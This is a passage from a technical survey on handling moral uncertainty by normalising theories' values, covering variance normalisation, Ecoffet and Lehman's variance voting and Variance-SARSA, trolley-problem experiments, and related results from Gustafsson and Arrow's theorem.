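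Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend straight-line distance by pointing out that only it treats all directions in the space alike. They accept that this may be a matter of mathematical taste. The axes of the space are options, and nobody can choose a direction halfway between two axes, so it is unclear why treating directions alike should matter morally. The argument does rule out the two rules based on distance from the mean to one extreme, because neither corresponds to a natural measure of distance.

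### What a little more credence achieves

The second definition comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the election if every way the others might vote is equally likely. Theories have credences instead of single votes, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask what happens when the credence in one theory rises by a tiny amount $p$ and nobody knows how the remaining credence is divided.

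If a theory favours option B over option A by a gap of $d$, giving it extra credence $p$ moves the balance towards B by about $pd$. This changes the choice only if A was ahead by less than that, and for small $p$ the chance of this is proportional to $pd$. If a theory's say is only its chance of changing the choice, equal say requires the average absolute difference between pairs of options to be the same for all theories.

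But under the theory's own values, some wins matter more than others. Deciding whether someone gets a pinprick is worth much less under utilitarianism than deciding whether a million people die. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply the chance of changing the choice by the improvement when it changes, which is again $d$. The result is proportional to $d^2$, and averaging it over all pairs of options gives twice the variance:

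$$\frac1{n^2}\sum_{a,b}\bigl(W_i(a)-W_i(b)\bigr)^2=2\sigma_i^2$$

In the worked example, the gaps between theory 1's scores for each pair of options are 1, 9 and 10. Their squares are 1, 81 and 100, so the small preference for A over B contributes almost nothing to the theory's variance.

The theories don't share a unit for measuring the improvement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require that the same scale be used to make the decision and to measure the improvement, and they prove that only variance normalisation then gives every theory the same expected gain. The proof also assumes that, before anything is known about the theories, all options are on a par and the availability of one option doesn't depend on which others are available. Real decisions often violate the second assumption, since someone who has the chance to lie can usually also tell the truth.

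MacAskill found this argument more compelling than the geometric one. It gives a better reason for squaring the gaps, because a gap counts once towards the chance of changing the decision and once towards the value of that change. In the geometric argument, the squares come from how distance is measured. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues base their tentative conclusion on both arguments, because variance is the only rule that follows from each under assumptions they find reasonable.

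### Can anyone be unfair to a theory?

Sepielli also rejects fairness between theories as a guide to how they compare, because a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. Someone might have too little credence in Kantianism, but if the calculation then goes against Kantianism, the theory has not been wronged. If little is at stake under a theory, its values should reflect that. He had similarly argued in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006) that equal treatment is implausible when theories have different amounts at stake.

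The reply is that a rule for moral uncertainty should not favour any theory. Average utilitarianism aims at the highest average wellbeing, and total utilitarianism at the highest sum. If someone sets the two theories' units equal in a world with one person, then in the actual world of billions of people, total utilitarianism determines almost every decision that affects the size of the population, even if they have much more credence in the average view. If they set the units equal in a world of $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision instead. Any exchange rate favours one theory or the other, and equal say is a way to pick a rate without favouritism.

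How well this works depends on what the rescaling is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible purposes: describing how the theories really compare, overriding the real comparison to prevent fanaticism, and supplying a scale where no real comparison exists. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is at all relevant to the first purpose, but they think it is clearly relevant to the other two.

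Sepielli's objection, like Szabo and colleagues' objection to Proportional Say, applies only where the theories are comparable. It therefore doesn't apply to the third purpose, but that purpose may cover fewer cases than it seems to. In his thesis, MacAskill says it seems clearly true that breaking a deathbed promise is much more wrong under standard non-consequentialist theories than under hedonistic utilitarianism. If so, even these very different theories are at least roughly comparable, and dividing each by its standard deviation may erase a real difference between them.

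### Counting the options

A mean and a standard deviation depend on how many options there are, and it is often arbitrary what counts as one option. MacAskill and colleagues give this example, in which both theories have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Suppose the person notices that there are two morally equivalent ways of doing D. If each counts as an option, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and normalisation shrinks theory 2's values by about 5% relative to theory 1's. Theory 2 loses influence because the option it ranks highest is counted twice, and this can change the decision. With a credence of 0.39 in theory 1, the person would choose D before the split and A after it.

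The remedy is to give each option a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and to use the weighted mean and variance. The two versions of D then share D's original weight, so the result does not change. Weights also let the rule handle many theories that have no best or worst possible option. Total utilitarianism has no upper limit, since one can always add another happy person, so its range over all possible options is infinite. Its variance can still be finite if the weights fall fast enough as the values become more extreme.

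Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person would assign before any evidence. They reject current probabilities because these change as the person learns, which would change the exchange rate between theories. The person might then choose an option knowing that they would regret it once they had chosen it. But few people could say what their fundamental prior is. Two people with the same credences in the same theories could also reach different decisions because their priors over options differ, and the principle of equal say doesn't determine which prior is right.

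### The options at hand or all possible options

The narrow form of the rule, which is the same as per-decision normalisation, calculates the spread over only the options in the present decision. The broad form calculates it over all the decisions the person might face, weighted by how likely they are, and keeps one exchange rate for all of them. The terms "narrow" and "broad" come from Sen.

The narrow form can lead to choices that go round in a circle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories:

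| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Theory 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With only two options available, the side with more credence wins. The person chooses B over A by 0.7 to 0.3, C over B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A over C by 0.6 to 0.4, so their choices form a cycle. Any narrow rule that equalises a statistical property has this problem, including Lockhart's. If A, B and C are the only possible options, the broad form gives them total scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the person always prefers C to B and B to A.

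A second argument for the broad form is that it is sensitive to stakes. Whether to tell a lie might be a minor question under utilitarianism and a serious one under Kantianism, but the narrow form treats every decision as equally important under every theory.

On the other side, the broad form is hard to use. The person would need to know roughly where an option stands among all possible options under each theory, whereas the narrow form only requires a look at the options available. It can also fail to find an obvious compromise, as a case from MacAskill's thesis brings out. Someone is equally divided between average and total utilitarianism and can bring about one of three worlds:

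- A has $N$ people with a wellbeing of 100
- B has $10N$ people with a wellbeing of 99
- C has $1000N$ people with a wellbeing of 1

B is 99% as good as the best world under both theories, whatever $N$ is. But no fixed exchange rate makes B win at every $N$. If one unit of average wellbeing is worth $M$ units of total wellbeing, B wins only when $M$ is between about $0.1N$ and $890N$. MacAskill compares $N=1$ with $N=1000$, but B wins in both cases if $M$ is 500. With $N=1$ and $N=10{,}000$, no single value of $M$ makes B win in both. The narrow form recalculates the rate for each decision and picks B at every $N$.

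MacAskill used this case to argue that the two theories are incomparable, not to support the narrow form, and his thesis tentatively prefers the broad form. The article does too, because it aims to state what makes a choice correct, and a standard of correctness need not be easy to apply. *Moral Uncertainty*, published the same year and sharing two of the article's authors, tentatively prefers the narrow form. MacAskill and colleagues argue there that if theories are truly incomparable, there is no fact about which has more at stake, so the narrow form cannot distort it. They also cite the philosopher Arif Ahmed for the view that an agent whose choices go in a circle need not be vulnerable to a money pump.

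The second argument for variance fits the broad form better, because it averages a theory's influence over all the decisions the person might face. A theory can have equal influence on average while having little influence on one decision and a lot on another. The practical objection to the broad form is also weaker for a trained agent than for a person, since the agent encounters a limited set of states and can estimate the average variance across them.

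## Variance voting in sequential decisions

Ecoffet and Lehman bring the broad form of the rule into reinforcement learning. They use the states the agent meets in place of all the decisions a person might face, and Q-values in place of the values of options, so that an action also counts for what it leads to. With $k$ actions, and $\mu_i(s)$ for the mean of theory $i$'s Q-values in state $s$, the theory's spread is

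$$\sigma_i^2=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S}\left[\frac1k\sum_a\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $S$ is the distribution of states the agent meets under its own policy. Each theory's vote for an action is a z-score calculated with this spread:

$$z_i(s,a)=\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\sigma_i^2}}$$

In each state the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total:

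$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_i C_i\,z_i(s,a)$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, one millionth in the experiments, prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions in every state.

Each state has its own mean, but the divisor $\sigma_i$ is the same in every state. Suppose the agent has two actions and visits two states equally often, and a theory's values for the actions differ by 10 in one state and 2 in the other. The variances are 25 and 1, their average is 13, and $\sigma_i$ is about 3.6. After division the gaps are 2.8 and 0.55, so the theory has five times as much influence in the first state. Per-decision normalisation would make both gaps 2.

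Because the average runs over time steps, its result depends on how finely the designer divides time. Steps at which all actions are equally good according to every theory make no difference, since they shrink every theory's variance by the same factor. But suppose a robot needs ten moves to carry an injured person to safety, and dropping the person at any move would be terrible according to utilitarianism. All ten moves have a large utilitarian gap, so they raise $\sigma_i$ and reduce utilitarianism's influence on the robot's other decisions. If the robot could do the same job in one move, that influence would fall much less.

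### From Nash voting to the variance

In Nash voting, a theory can put its whole budget on its favourite action even if it barely prefers it. Ecoffet and Lehman show that variance voting results, under certain assumptions, if the theories have to vote sincerely. They require each theory's votes to be an affine transformation of its Q-values, which means that the theory can shift and rescale the values but not change their proportions:

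$$V_i(s,a)=\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\beta_i(s)}{\alpha_i}$$

The only parameters still free for the theory are $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i(s)$. The shift $\beta_i(s)$ may differ between states, because adding the same amount to every vote in a state never changes the winner. The scale $\alpha_i$ has to stay the same throughout the episode. Otherwise the theory's votes could be inflated in the states where extra votes would help it most.

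Let the episode have $n$ steps, the cost be quadratic, and each theory have a budget of $nk$. (Any other budget would rescale all the theories' votes alike.) The cost in state $s$ is

$$\sum_a\frac{\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-\beta_i(s)\bigr)^2}{\alpha_i^2}$$

Since the shift can't affect the outcome, the theory chooses the one that costs least. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\beta_i(s)=\mu_i(s)$. It then makes its votes as large as the budget allows, because adding weight to a sincere vote can only move the choice towards actions the theory values more. Spending exactly $nk$ over the episode requires

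$$\alpha_i^2=\frac1n\sum_s\frac1k\sum_a\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\bigr)^2$$

which is the average variance over the states visited, as in the formula for $\sigma_i^2$.

The derivation makes the strong assumption, as Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge, that the sequence of states is fixed. An agent that lies to the guard meets different states from one that doesn't, so a theory's votes partly determine which later votes count against its voting budget. The derivation gives a good reason to average the variance over states, but it does not prove that sincere Nash voters would arrive at the same rule when their votes affect which states occur.

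The quadratic cost matters as well. With an absolute-value cost, a calculation that Ecoffet and Lehman do not give, the cheapest shift is the median $m_i(s)$ of the theory's Q-values, and the scale becomes the mean absolute deviation from it:

$$\alpha_i=\frac1n\sum_s\frac1k\sum_a\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-m_i(s)\bigr|$$

Taxicab distance gave this same quantity in the philosophical argument. The theory above, with gaps of 10 and 2, would have a scale of 3 instead of 3.6. A theory with a gap of 6 in both states has a scale of 3 either way. The quadratic cost therefore reduces the first theory's influence relative to the second by about a sixth, because the first theory's stakes are uneven.

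Ecoffet and Lehman's main Nash voting results use the absolute-value cost, while their variance voting corresponds to the quadratic cost. So when they compare the two rules, they change the cost as well as remove tactical votes. The change in cost makes no difference in a single state with two actions, where the standard deviation and the mean absolute deviation are both half the gap between the actions' values.

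### Variance-SARSA

The policy depends on the Q-values, and the Q-values depend on the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman learn both together with an algorithm they call Variance-SARSA. SARSA is a standard learning method named after the five things it uses: a state, an action, a reward, the next state and the next action. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, each theory's network adjusts $Q_i(s,a)$ towards the target

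$$y_i=W_i(s,a,s')+\gamma_i\,Q_i(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Usually this is the winner of the vote. To make the agent explore, it is sometimes a random action, 10% of the time at the start of training and never by the end.

A second small network for each theory estimates $\sigma_i^2$ from the credences alone. At every step, training moves its output towards the variance of the theory's Q-values in the current state, using a squared-error loss. Because the state isn't an input, the output with the smallest error is the average variance over all the states visited, which is the quantity in the formula. In the trolley problems, this average therefore also covers different numbers of people on the track.

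As in Nash voting, the Q-networks take the credences as input. The training program draws new credences at random for each episode. A designer can then change the credences without retraining, and can see how behaviour would change across the whole range before choosing any. The variance also has to depend on the credences, because a different balance between the theories produces a different policy, which changes both the Q-values and the states visited.

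### The illusion of control

Ordinary Q-learning uses $\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$ in its target instead of $Q_i(s',a')$. This is the value of the action that theory $i$ would choose next, so each theory's values are correct only if that theory will make every later decision alone. The mistaken assumption that it will is known as the illusion of control.

The inflated utilitarian Q-value of lying in the guard trolley problem is one example. Deontology's Q-value has the opposite mistake built in. It assumes that deontology will prevail at the second step, so lying seems to cost only 0.5 when it may lead to a push that costs another 4. With five people on the track, the value of lying minus the value of not lying is:

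| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | +4 | −0.5 |
| SARSA, if the agent will push | +4 | −4.5 |
| SARSA, if the agent will not push | 0 | −0.5 |

A theory's weight is its credence divided by its spread. Let $r$ be utilitarianism's weight divided by deontology's. At the second step, pushing gains 4 under utilitarianism and loses 4 under deontology, so the agent pushes if $r$ is above 1. With Q-learning, it lies if $4r$ exceeds 0.5, which means $r$ is above 0.125. If $r$ is between 0.125 and 1, the agent lies to the guard but then doesn't push the large man, so the lie is pointless.

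With SARSA, if $r$ is below 1, the Q-values reflect that no push will follow, so lying has no benefit under utilitarianism and the agent doesn't lie. If $r$ is above 1, the agent would push, but it lies only if $4r$ exceeds 4.5 ($r > 1.125$), so it never lies without then pushing.

The trained agents behaved much like this. With Q-learning, the agent often lied and then failed to push. With Variance-SARSA, it did so only in rare cases near the decision boundary, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to imprecise training. Precision is probably hard there because the Q-value of lying jumps by 4 at $r=1$ under both theories, in opposite directions. If the utilitarian network places the jump at slightly too low an $r$, lying looks worthwhile even though the agent will not push. The plots for this problem oscillated around an equilibrium, and Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that lowering the learning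 rate over time might settle them.

Nash voting with the absolute-value cost also rarely produced the pointless lie. Its networks learn from the results of whole episodes, including the other theory's votes, so their training does not assume that a theory will control later decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman again attribute the exceptions to unstable training.

Some of those exceptions may result from the game itself. In a version with two votes, utilitarianism has to win both to get the push, while deontology has to win only one. Suppose the credences, and therefore the weighted budgets, are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Utilitarianism gets the push only if it outspends deontology on the first vote by less than 0.2. If the margin is larger, it wins the vote to lie and then loses the vote to push. This can happen even if both theories play well, when neither can predict the other's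 spending.

### One weighted reward

The idea of evaluating the policy actually followed predates Ecoffet and Lehman's paper. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe an agent built from subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent reports its Q-values to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total Q-value. They found that the agent behaves optimally if the subagents learn with SARSA and suboptimally if they use Q-learning.

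For variance voting, this means that once the spreads are fixed, the rule is equivalent to ordinary learning on a single reward. Write $w_i=C_i/\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}$ for each theory's weight and $Q_w=\sum_i w_iQ_i$ for the weighted sum. If all the theories use the same discount factor $\gamma$, then

$$Q_w(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i w_iW_i(s,a,s')+\gamma\,Q_w(s',\pi(s'))\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i w_iW_i(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_w(s',a')\right]$$

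The second step holds because $\pi$ always chooses the action with the highest $Q_w$. The result is the standard equation for the best policy under the reward $\sum_i w_iW_i$. Variance voting with fixed spreads is therefore MEC, where the spreads determine the exchange rate. If the theories discount the future at different rates, as Ecoffet and Lehman's definitions allow, the sum no longer reduces to one equation, so the equivalence fails. In their experiments, every $\gamma_i$ was 1.

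Q-learning takes the maximum over next actions separately for each theory, before the values are summed. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that this overestimates the value of states where the subagents, which it calls advisors, disagree. In its simplest example, an agent can reach one advisor's goal, reach the other's, or stay where it is, and reaching either goal ends the episode. If each goal is worth 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, going to a goal scores 1. Staying scores 1.8, because each advisor's value assumes the agent will go to that advisor's goal at the next step, so the agent never moves.

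This happens whenever $\gamma$ is larger than each goal's share of the total reward, which is always true when $\gamma = 1$, the value Ecoffet and Lehman use. A robot that learned each moral theory's values this way could keep putting off a choice between two rescues until it was too late for both.

Laroche and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a maze game with up to 75 pieces of fruit and two ghosts, where each possible fruit position had its own advisor. With Q-learning and $\gamma=0.9$, the player went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost approached. When the advisors evaluated the policy the player was following, the player came close to the best possible score. Their proof does not cover this result. It requires every advisor to have the full state, as Ecoffet and Lehman's networks do, but each advisor in the maze received only the player's position and whether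 its own fruit was there.

### Sequences that every theory ranks lower

If a policy maximises a weighted sum of the theories' expected totals, no other policy can have a higher expected total under every theory, because that policy would then have a higher weighted sum too. Ecoffet and Lehman prove this Pareto property for variance voting action by action, and the equivalence extends it to whole policies as long as the spreads stay fixed.

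Per-decision normalisation doesn't have this property, even if credences never change. Consider an agent with a credence of one third in each of three theories, which can accept or refuse three proposals in turn. Refusing always scores 0, and accepting scores:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Second proposal | 1 | −10 | 1 |
| Third proposal | −10 | 1 | 1 |

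With two options, per-decision normalisation makes the gap between them the same size for every theory. Two theories therefore outvote the third each time, and the agent accepts all three proposals, for a total of −8 under every theory. Across-state normalisation gives the theories the same divisor, because each has gaps of 1, 1 and 10. The loss of 10 then outweighs the two gains of 1 in each decision, so the agent refuses every proposal.

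Gustafsson reaches a similar result with two theories and credences that change. An agent divides its credence equally between the theories and is about to learn of a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them, say to 0.6. It then has to choose between going up and going down:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up, if the argument favours theory 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Up, if the argument favours theory 2 | 1 | 5 |
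| Down, in either case | 4 | 4 |

Under per-decision normalisation, the agent goes up in both cases and follows whichever theory has become more credible. If theory 1 is true, the argument will favour it with probability 0.6, so the expected value of this plan under theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value under theory 2 is also 3.4, whereas going down is worth 4 under each theory. The agent can know this in advance without comparing the theories' units. My Favourite Theory and the Borda count fail in the same way.

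Using one fixed normaliser avoids the problem. Over the two situations, each theory has gaps of 1 and 3, so both have the same spread. In either situation, going up gains 0.6 × 1 under the more credible theory and loses 0.4 × 3 under the other, so the agent goes down. Gustafsson makes the general point that MEC never chooses a plan that is worse under every theory as long as the exchange rates stay constant, even if they are arbitrary.

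It is less clear whether Ecoffet and Lehman's agent has constant exchange rates, because its variance network takes the credences as input. In Gustafsson's example, the agent has a credence of 0.6 in theory 1 only in the first situation, so a network trained on such episodes would average over only that situation for those credences. This amounts to per-decision normalisation, and the agent would go up again.

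Gustafsson gives a second version where the stakes do not depend on the argument. Going down is worth 6 under both theories. Going up is worth 7 under one theory and 1 under the other, and chance decides which theory gets the 7. Per-decision normalisation then has an expected value of 5.3 under each theory, compared with 6 for always going down. In this version, the variance network would be trained on both situations at every credence, so the agent would always go down. Ecoffet and Lehman's training is closer to this version, because it draws credences at random for each episode and keeps them fixed throughout.

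Even so, changing the credences can change the policy and the states visited, and therefore the exchange rate. If a designer revises the credences of an agent already in use, Gustafsson's guarantee no longer covers the whole sequence. The designer could restore the guarantee by keeping the old spreads, but the theories might not have equal influence under the new policy.

Gustafsson also objects to calculating the spread over a whole decision tree, because a choice would then depend on options the agent can no longer reach. If going up in the second situation were worth 10 under theory 2 instead of 5, theory 2's spread would rise from 1.12 to 2.37, and its vote in the first situation would shrink by more than half. The agent would then go up in the first situation, by 0.54 to 0.51, although nothing about that situation had changed.

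An agent that keeps the spreads it learned in training avoids this fault, because it doesn't recalculate them for each tree. But its exchange rate, and therefore its choices, then depend on the mixture of situations in its training. Gustafsson considers it implausible that what one ought to do now should depend on a prior one held in the past, and dependence on old training data seems no easier to defend. He doubts that any non-arbitrary exchange rate exists, and concludes that MEC with an arbitrary but constant rate may still be the best approach available.

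A constant rate does not help if credences differ between the options of a single decision. In Szabo and Modgil's firefighter example, MEC picks the room that both theories rank lower, even though the theories already share a scale. Gustafsson's agent changes its credences between decisions but applies the same credences to every option within a decision.

### When the spreads never settle

This assumes that the spreads settle, as they did in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments. But Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed an example in which Variance-SARSA cannot converge. Two theories have a credence of 0.5 each. From the starting state, action $a_0$ leads to state $s_1$ and action $a_1$ leads to state $s_2$, and in either state the agent makes one more choice. If it makes that choice well, the route through $s_1$ is worth 0 under theory 1 and 100 under theory 2, while the route through $s_2$ is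 worth 100 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2. The theories agree about what to do in $s_1$ and $s_2$ and disagree only about the first step.

Suppose the agent currently chooses $a_0$. In the starting state, both theories have a gap of 100, or a variance of 2,500. In $s_1$ the gap is 4 under theory 1 and 20 under theory 2, for variances of 4 and 100. The agent visits these two states equally often, so

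$$\sigma_1^2=\frac{2500+4}{2}=1252,\qquad \sigma_2^2=\frac{2500+100}{2}=1300$$

The total vote for $a_0$ is

$$0.5\times\frac{-50}{\sqrt{1252}}+0.5\times\frac{50}{\sqrt{1300}}\approx-0.01317$$

and the vote for $a_1$ is +0.01317. The agent therefore switches to $a_1$. The example is symmetrical, so on the other route theory 1 has the larger variance, and the vote now favours $a_0$ by the same amount. The agent switches back, and so on forever.

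Whichever theory wins the vote at the first step loses influence, because its preferred route leads to a state where it has more at stake. The derivation from Nash voting excluded this effect by fixing the sequence of states. It is also odd that theory 2 loses the contested decision because of its strong preference in $s_1$, where theory 1 agrees with it.

With these numbers, the agent keeps switching only if its credence in theory 1 is between about 0.495 and 0.505. But the range grows quickly if one of the rejected options gets worse. If the wrong choice in $s_1$ were worth −100 under theory 2 instead of 80, and the wrong choice in $s_2$ were equally bad under theory 1, the agent would keep switching at any credence between 0.31 and 0.69, even though it would never take either of those options. The trained agent's choice at the first step would then depend on when training stopped.

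Ecoffet and Lehman propose a remedy called Variance-PG, where PG stands for policy gradient, a family of methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. It would learn the Q-values and spreads as before but let the agent choose at random. With $z_i(s,a)$ again standing for theory $i$'s vote, each training step would move the policy's parameters $\theta$ along

$$\Bigl(\sum_i C_i\,z_i(s,a)\Bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

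so that actions with positive votes become more likely and actions with negative votes less likely. In the original example, an agent that chooses $a_0$ half the time has a variance of 1,276 under both theories, and the votes cancel. If $a_0$ became more likely, theory 2's spread would grow and the votes would favour $a_1$, which would push the policy back towards an even split.

Ecoffet and Lehman hypothesise that Variance-PG would always reach a stable equilibrium if training were perfect, but they neither proved this nor tested the algorithm. At that equilibrium, the agent would decide the contested first step by lottery, which would bring back some of the randomness of random dictator, but it would still follow the theories' shared preference in $s_1$ and $s_2$.

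## What variance voting chooses: stakes, compromise and added options

Whether variance voting responds to stakes depends on which decisions are used to calculate the spread. Under per-decision normalisation, each theory in the classic trolley problem votes +1 for the option it prefers and −1 for the other. The more credible theory therefore wins, as in Nash voting, whether two people are on the track or ten.

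Across-state normalisation makes the number matter. The gap between switching and doing nothing is $X-1$ under utilitarianism and 1 under deontology, and with two options the standard deviation is half the gap. Ecoffet and Lehman drew $X$ evenly from 1 to 10 in training, which makes the average of $(X-1)^2$ equal to 27. The two spreads are then $\sqrt{27}/2\approx2.598$ and 0.5. If $C_u$ is the credence in utilitarianism, the agent switches when

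$$C_u\,\frac{X-1}{2.598}>(1-C_u)\,\frac{1}{0.5}\quad\text{or}\quad C_u>\frac{5.196}{4.196+X}$$

This threshold is 0.84 for two people, 0.57 for five and 0.37 for ten. With one person on each track it is 1, as stakes sensitivity requires.

The formula treats the dilemma as one decision, whereas the gridworld agent makes several moves. But each move leads to one of the same two outcomes, so the ratio between the spreads should be close to the formula's. As predicted, the trained agents needed less credence in utilitarianism to switch as $X$ grew. Ecoffet and Lehman found this even with only one trolley per episode, where the stakes had no effect on Nash voting.

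The threshold also depends on the other cases the agent meets in training. If $X$ ranged from 1 to 100, the same calculation would require a credence of 0.86 to save ten people, instead of 0.37, because ten would be small relative to most other values of $X$. The robot would be more passive even though the designer hadn't changed any theory or credence.

### The compromise in the double trolley problem

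In the double trolley problem, Ecoffet and Lehman found that variance voting chose to switch the trolley onto two people, a compromise that Nash voting almost never chose. Variance voting chose it when the two credences were fairly similar, and over a wider range of credences as $X$ rose.

With ten people on the main track, per-decision normalisation gives these votes:

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Total at equal credences |
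|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Switch | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Nothing | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Switching is nearly as good as pushing under utilitarianism and far better under deontology. It beats doing nothing when $C_u$ is above 0.23 ($1.99\,C_u>0.59\,(1-C_u)$) and beats pushing when $C_u$ is below 0.88 ($1.77\,(1-C_u)>0.25\,C_u$). Between those values, the agent chooses switching, which neither theory ranks first.

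The trained agent used one spread for all values of $X$, which changes the range:

| People on the main track | Switch wins, per-decision | Switch wins, across-state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 to 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.23 to 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.80 |

The upper limit is 0.80 in every state because switching instead of pushing always harms exactly one more person. Only the lower limit changes with $X$.

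Variance voting cannot choose every compromise, because it adds weighted values and so never chooses an option if some lottery over the others is better under every theory. Suppose $X$ is 2.2, which the experiments allow because $X$ need not be whole. Switching is still second best under both theories. But a lottery that pushes a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing has the same expected value as switching under deontology, −1, and a better one under utilitarianism, −1.9 against −2. A slightly higher chance of doing nothing makes the lottery better under both. No credences would make the agent switch unless $X$ exceeds 2⅓.

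### A button that nobody wants to press

In the doomsday trolley problem, the variance-voting agent never chose the added option, which scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. Yet adding it changed the agent's choice from switching to doing nothing over a large part of the plot. Nash voting was unaffected because, in a single decision, it follows the more credible theory regardless of the other options.

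Averaged over $X$ from 1 to 10, the new option raises utilitarianism's standard deviation from 2.6 to 139.9, and deontology's from 0.5 to 4.5. The agent now switches only when

$$C_u>\frac{31.1}{30.1+X}$$

For ten people, the threshold rises from 0.37 to 0.78. An agent with equal credences would save the ten people if there were no button but let them be hit if there were. Ecoffet and Lehman explain that both theories now use some of their voting power to oppose doomsday, and utilitarianism uses more.

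Adding the button raises the weight of one unit of deontological wrong from the equivalent of 5.2 people harmed to 31.1. The new figure is close to 30, the ratio between the two doomsday values, because those values account for most of the spread under each theory. If doomsday scored −1,000 under deontology instead of −10, the threshold for ten people would fall to 0.03. The agent's choice in an ordinary trolley problem would therefore depend on the designer's guess about how wrong the worst option is.

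The effect also spreads to decisions without a button, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. Suppose the button appears in only some training episodes and the rest are classic trolley problems. The agent uses the same average spread in both, so its behaviour changes in the classic problems too:

| Share of episodes with the button | Credence needed to save ten people |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
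| 1 in 1,000 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.70 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.77 |

Because variance squares each value's distance from the mean, rare catastrophes in the training data could determine how the agent acts in ordinary situations, even if it always avoids such catastrophes.

### Leaving the button out of the count

An obvious remedy is to remove any option that every theory ranks below the same alternative, then calculate the spreads over the remaining options, which form the Pareto frontier. This works in the doomsday problem, where the threshold returns to 0.37.

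Ecoffet and Lehman object that it stops working if a third theory prefers doomsday, however little credence the agent has in it. With a credence of 0.001 in such a theory, the button is back on the frontier and the threshold for ten people rises to about 0.78. The third theory has almost no votes, but its presence gives deontology a large advantage. Ignoring theories below some minimum credence would prevent this, but it would make the method less robust to how theories are individuated, just as it does under random dictator.

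The remedy also fails when two ordinary theories disagree about the added option. In the double trolley problem, suppose ten people are on the main track and the agent can only switch or do nothing. With across-state normalisation, it switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.35. If the agent could also push the large man, the threshold falls to 0.14. An agent with a credence of 0.25 therefore lets the ten people be hit when the man is absent but switches to save them when he is present, even though it does not push him. The remedy does not remove pushing because it is the best option under utilitarianism and is therefore on the frontier.

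Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest calculating the spread only over actions that the current policy takes, but leave this to future work. The suggestion would need further definition, because a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, and a single action has no spread.

### Pareto, and what Arrow's theorem rules out

Variance voting does satisfy Pareto. Suppose that in state $s$ every theory values action $a'$ at least as highly as action $a$, and that some theory with nonzero credence values it more highly. Each theory uses the same mean and divisor for both actions, so the means cancel and the difference between the two totals is

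$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}}>0$$

Every term is zero or positive and at least one is positive, so the agent never chooses $a$ while $a'$ is available. The proof assumes that training has settled, so that the Q-values and spreads are accurate and fixed.

Ecoffet and Lehman conclude from Arrow's theorem that, because variance voting satisfies Pareto, it must sometimes violate IIA. They add that the theorem may make the doomsday problem impossible to fix. This argument skips a step, because Arrow's condition differs from theirs. Their IIA concerns a change in the available options while the theories stay the same. Arrow kept the options fixed and required that, when voters' preferences change, the collective ranking of two options stay the same as long as no voter changes their ranking of those two.

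Variance voting also violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the doomsday problem with ten people on the track, equal credences and per-decision normalisation, the agent switches if doomsday would harm 12 people but does nothing if it would harm 300. The credence in utilitarianism above which the agent switches rises from 0.11 to 0.77, even though each theory's values for switching and doing nothing are the same in both cases.

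The argument has a second gap, because Arrow's theorem is about voters who submit rankings, while variance voting uses the sizes of the differences between options. The economist Amartya Sen closed this gap in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) by proving that Arrow's result still holds if voters submit numerical values, provided that multiplying one voter's values by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the outcome.

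Suppose a theory values A at 5 and B at 3. Stretching and shifting its scale can turn these numbers into 1,000 and 0, or any other pair in which A is higher. A rule that depends only on these two values and ignores the scale can therefore use only the fact that A ranks above B, as in Arrow's setting.

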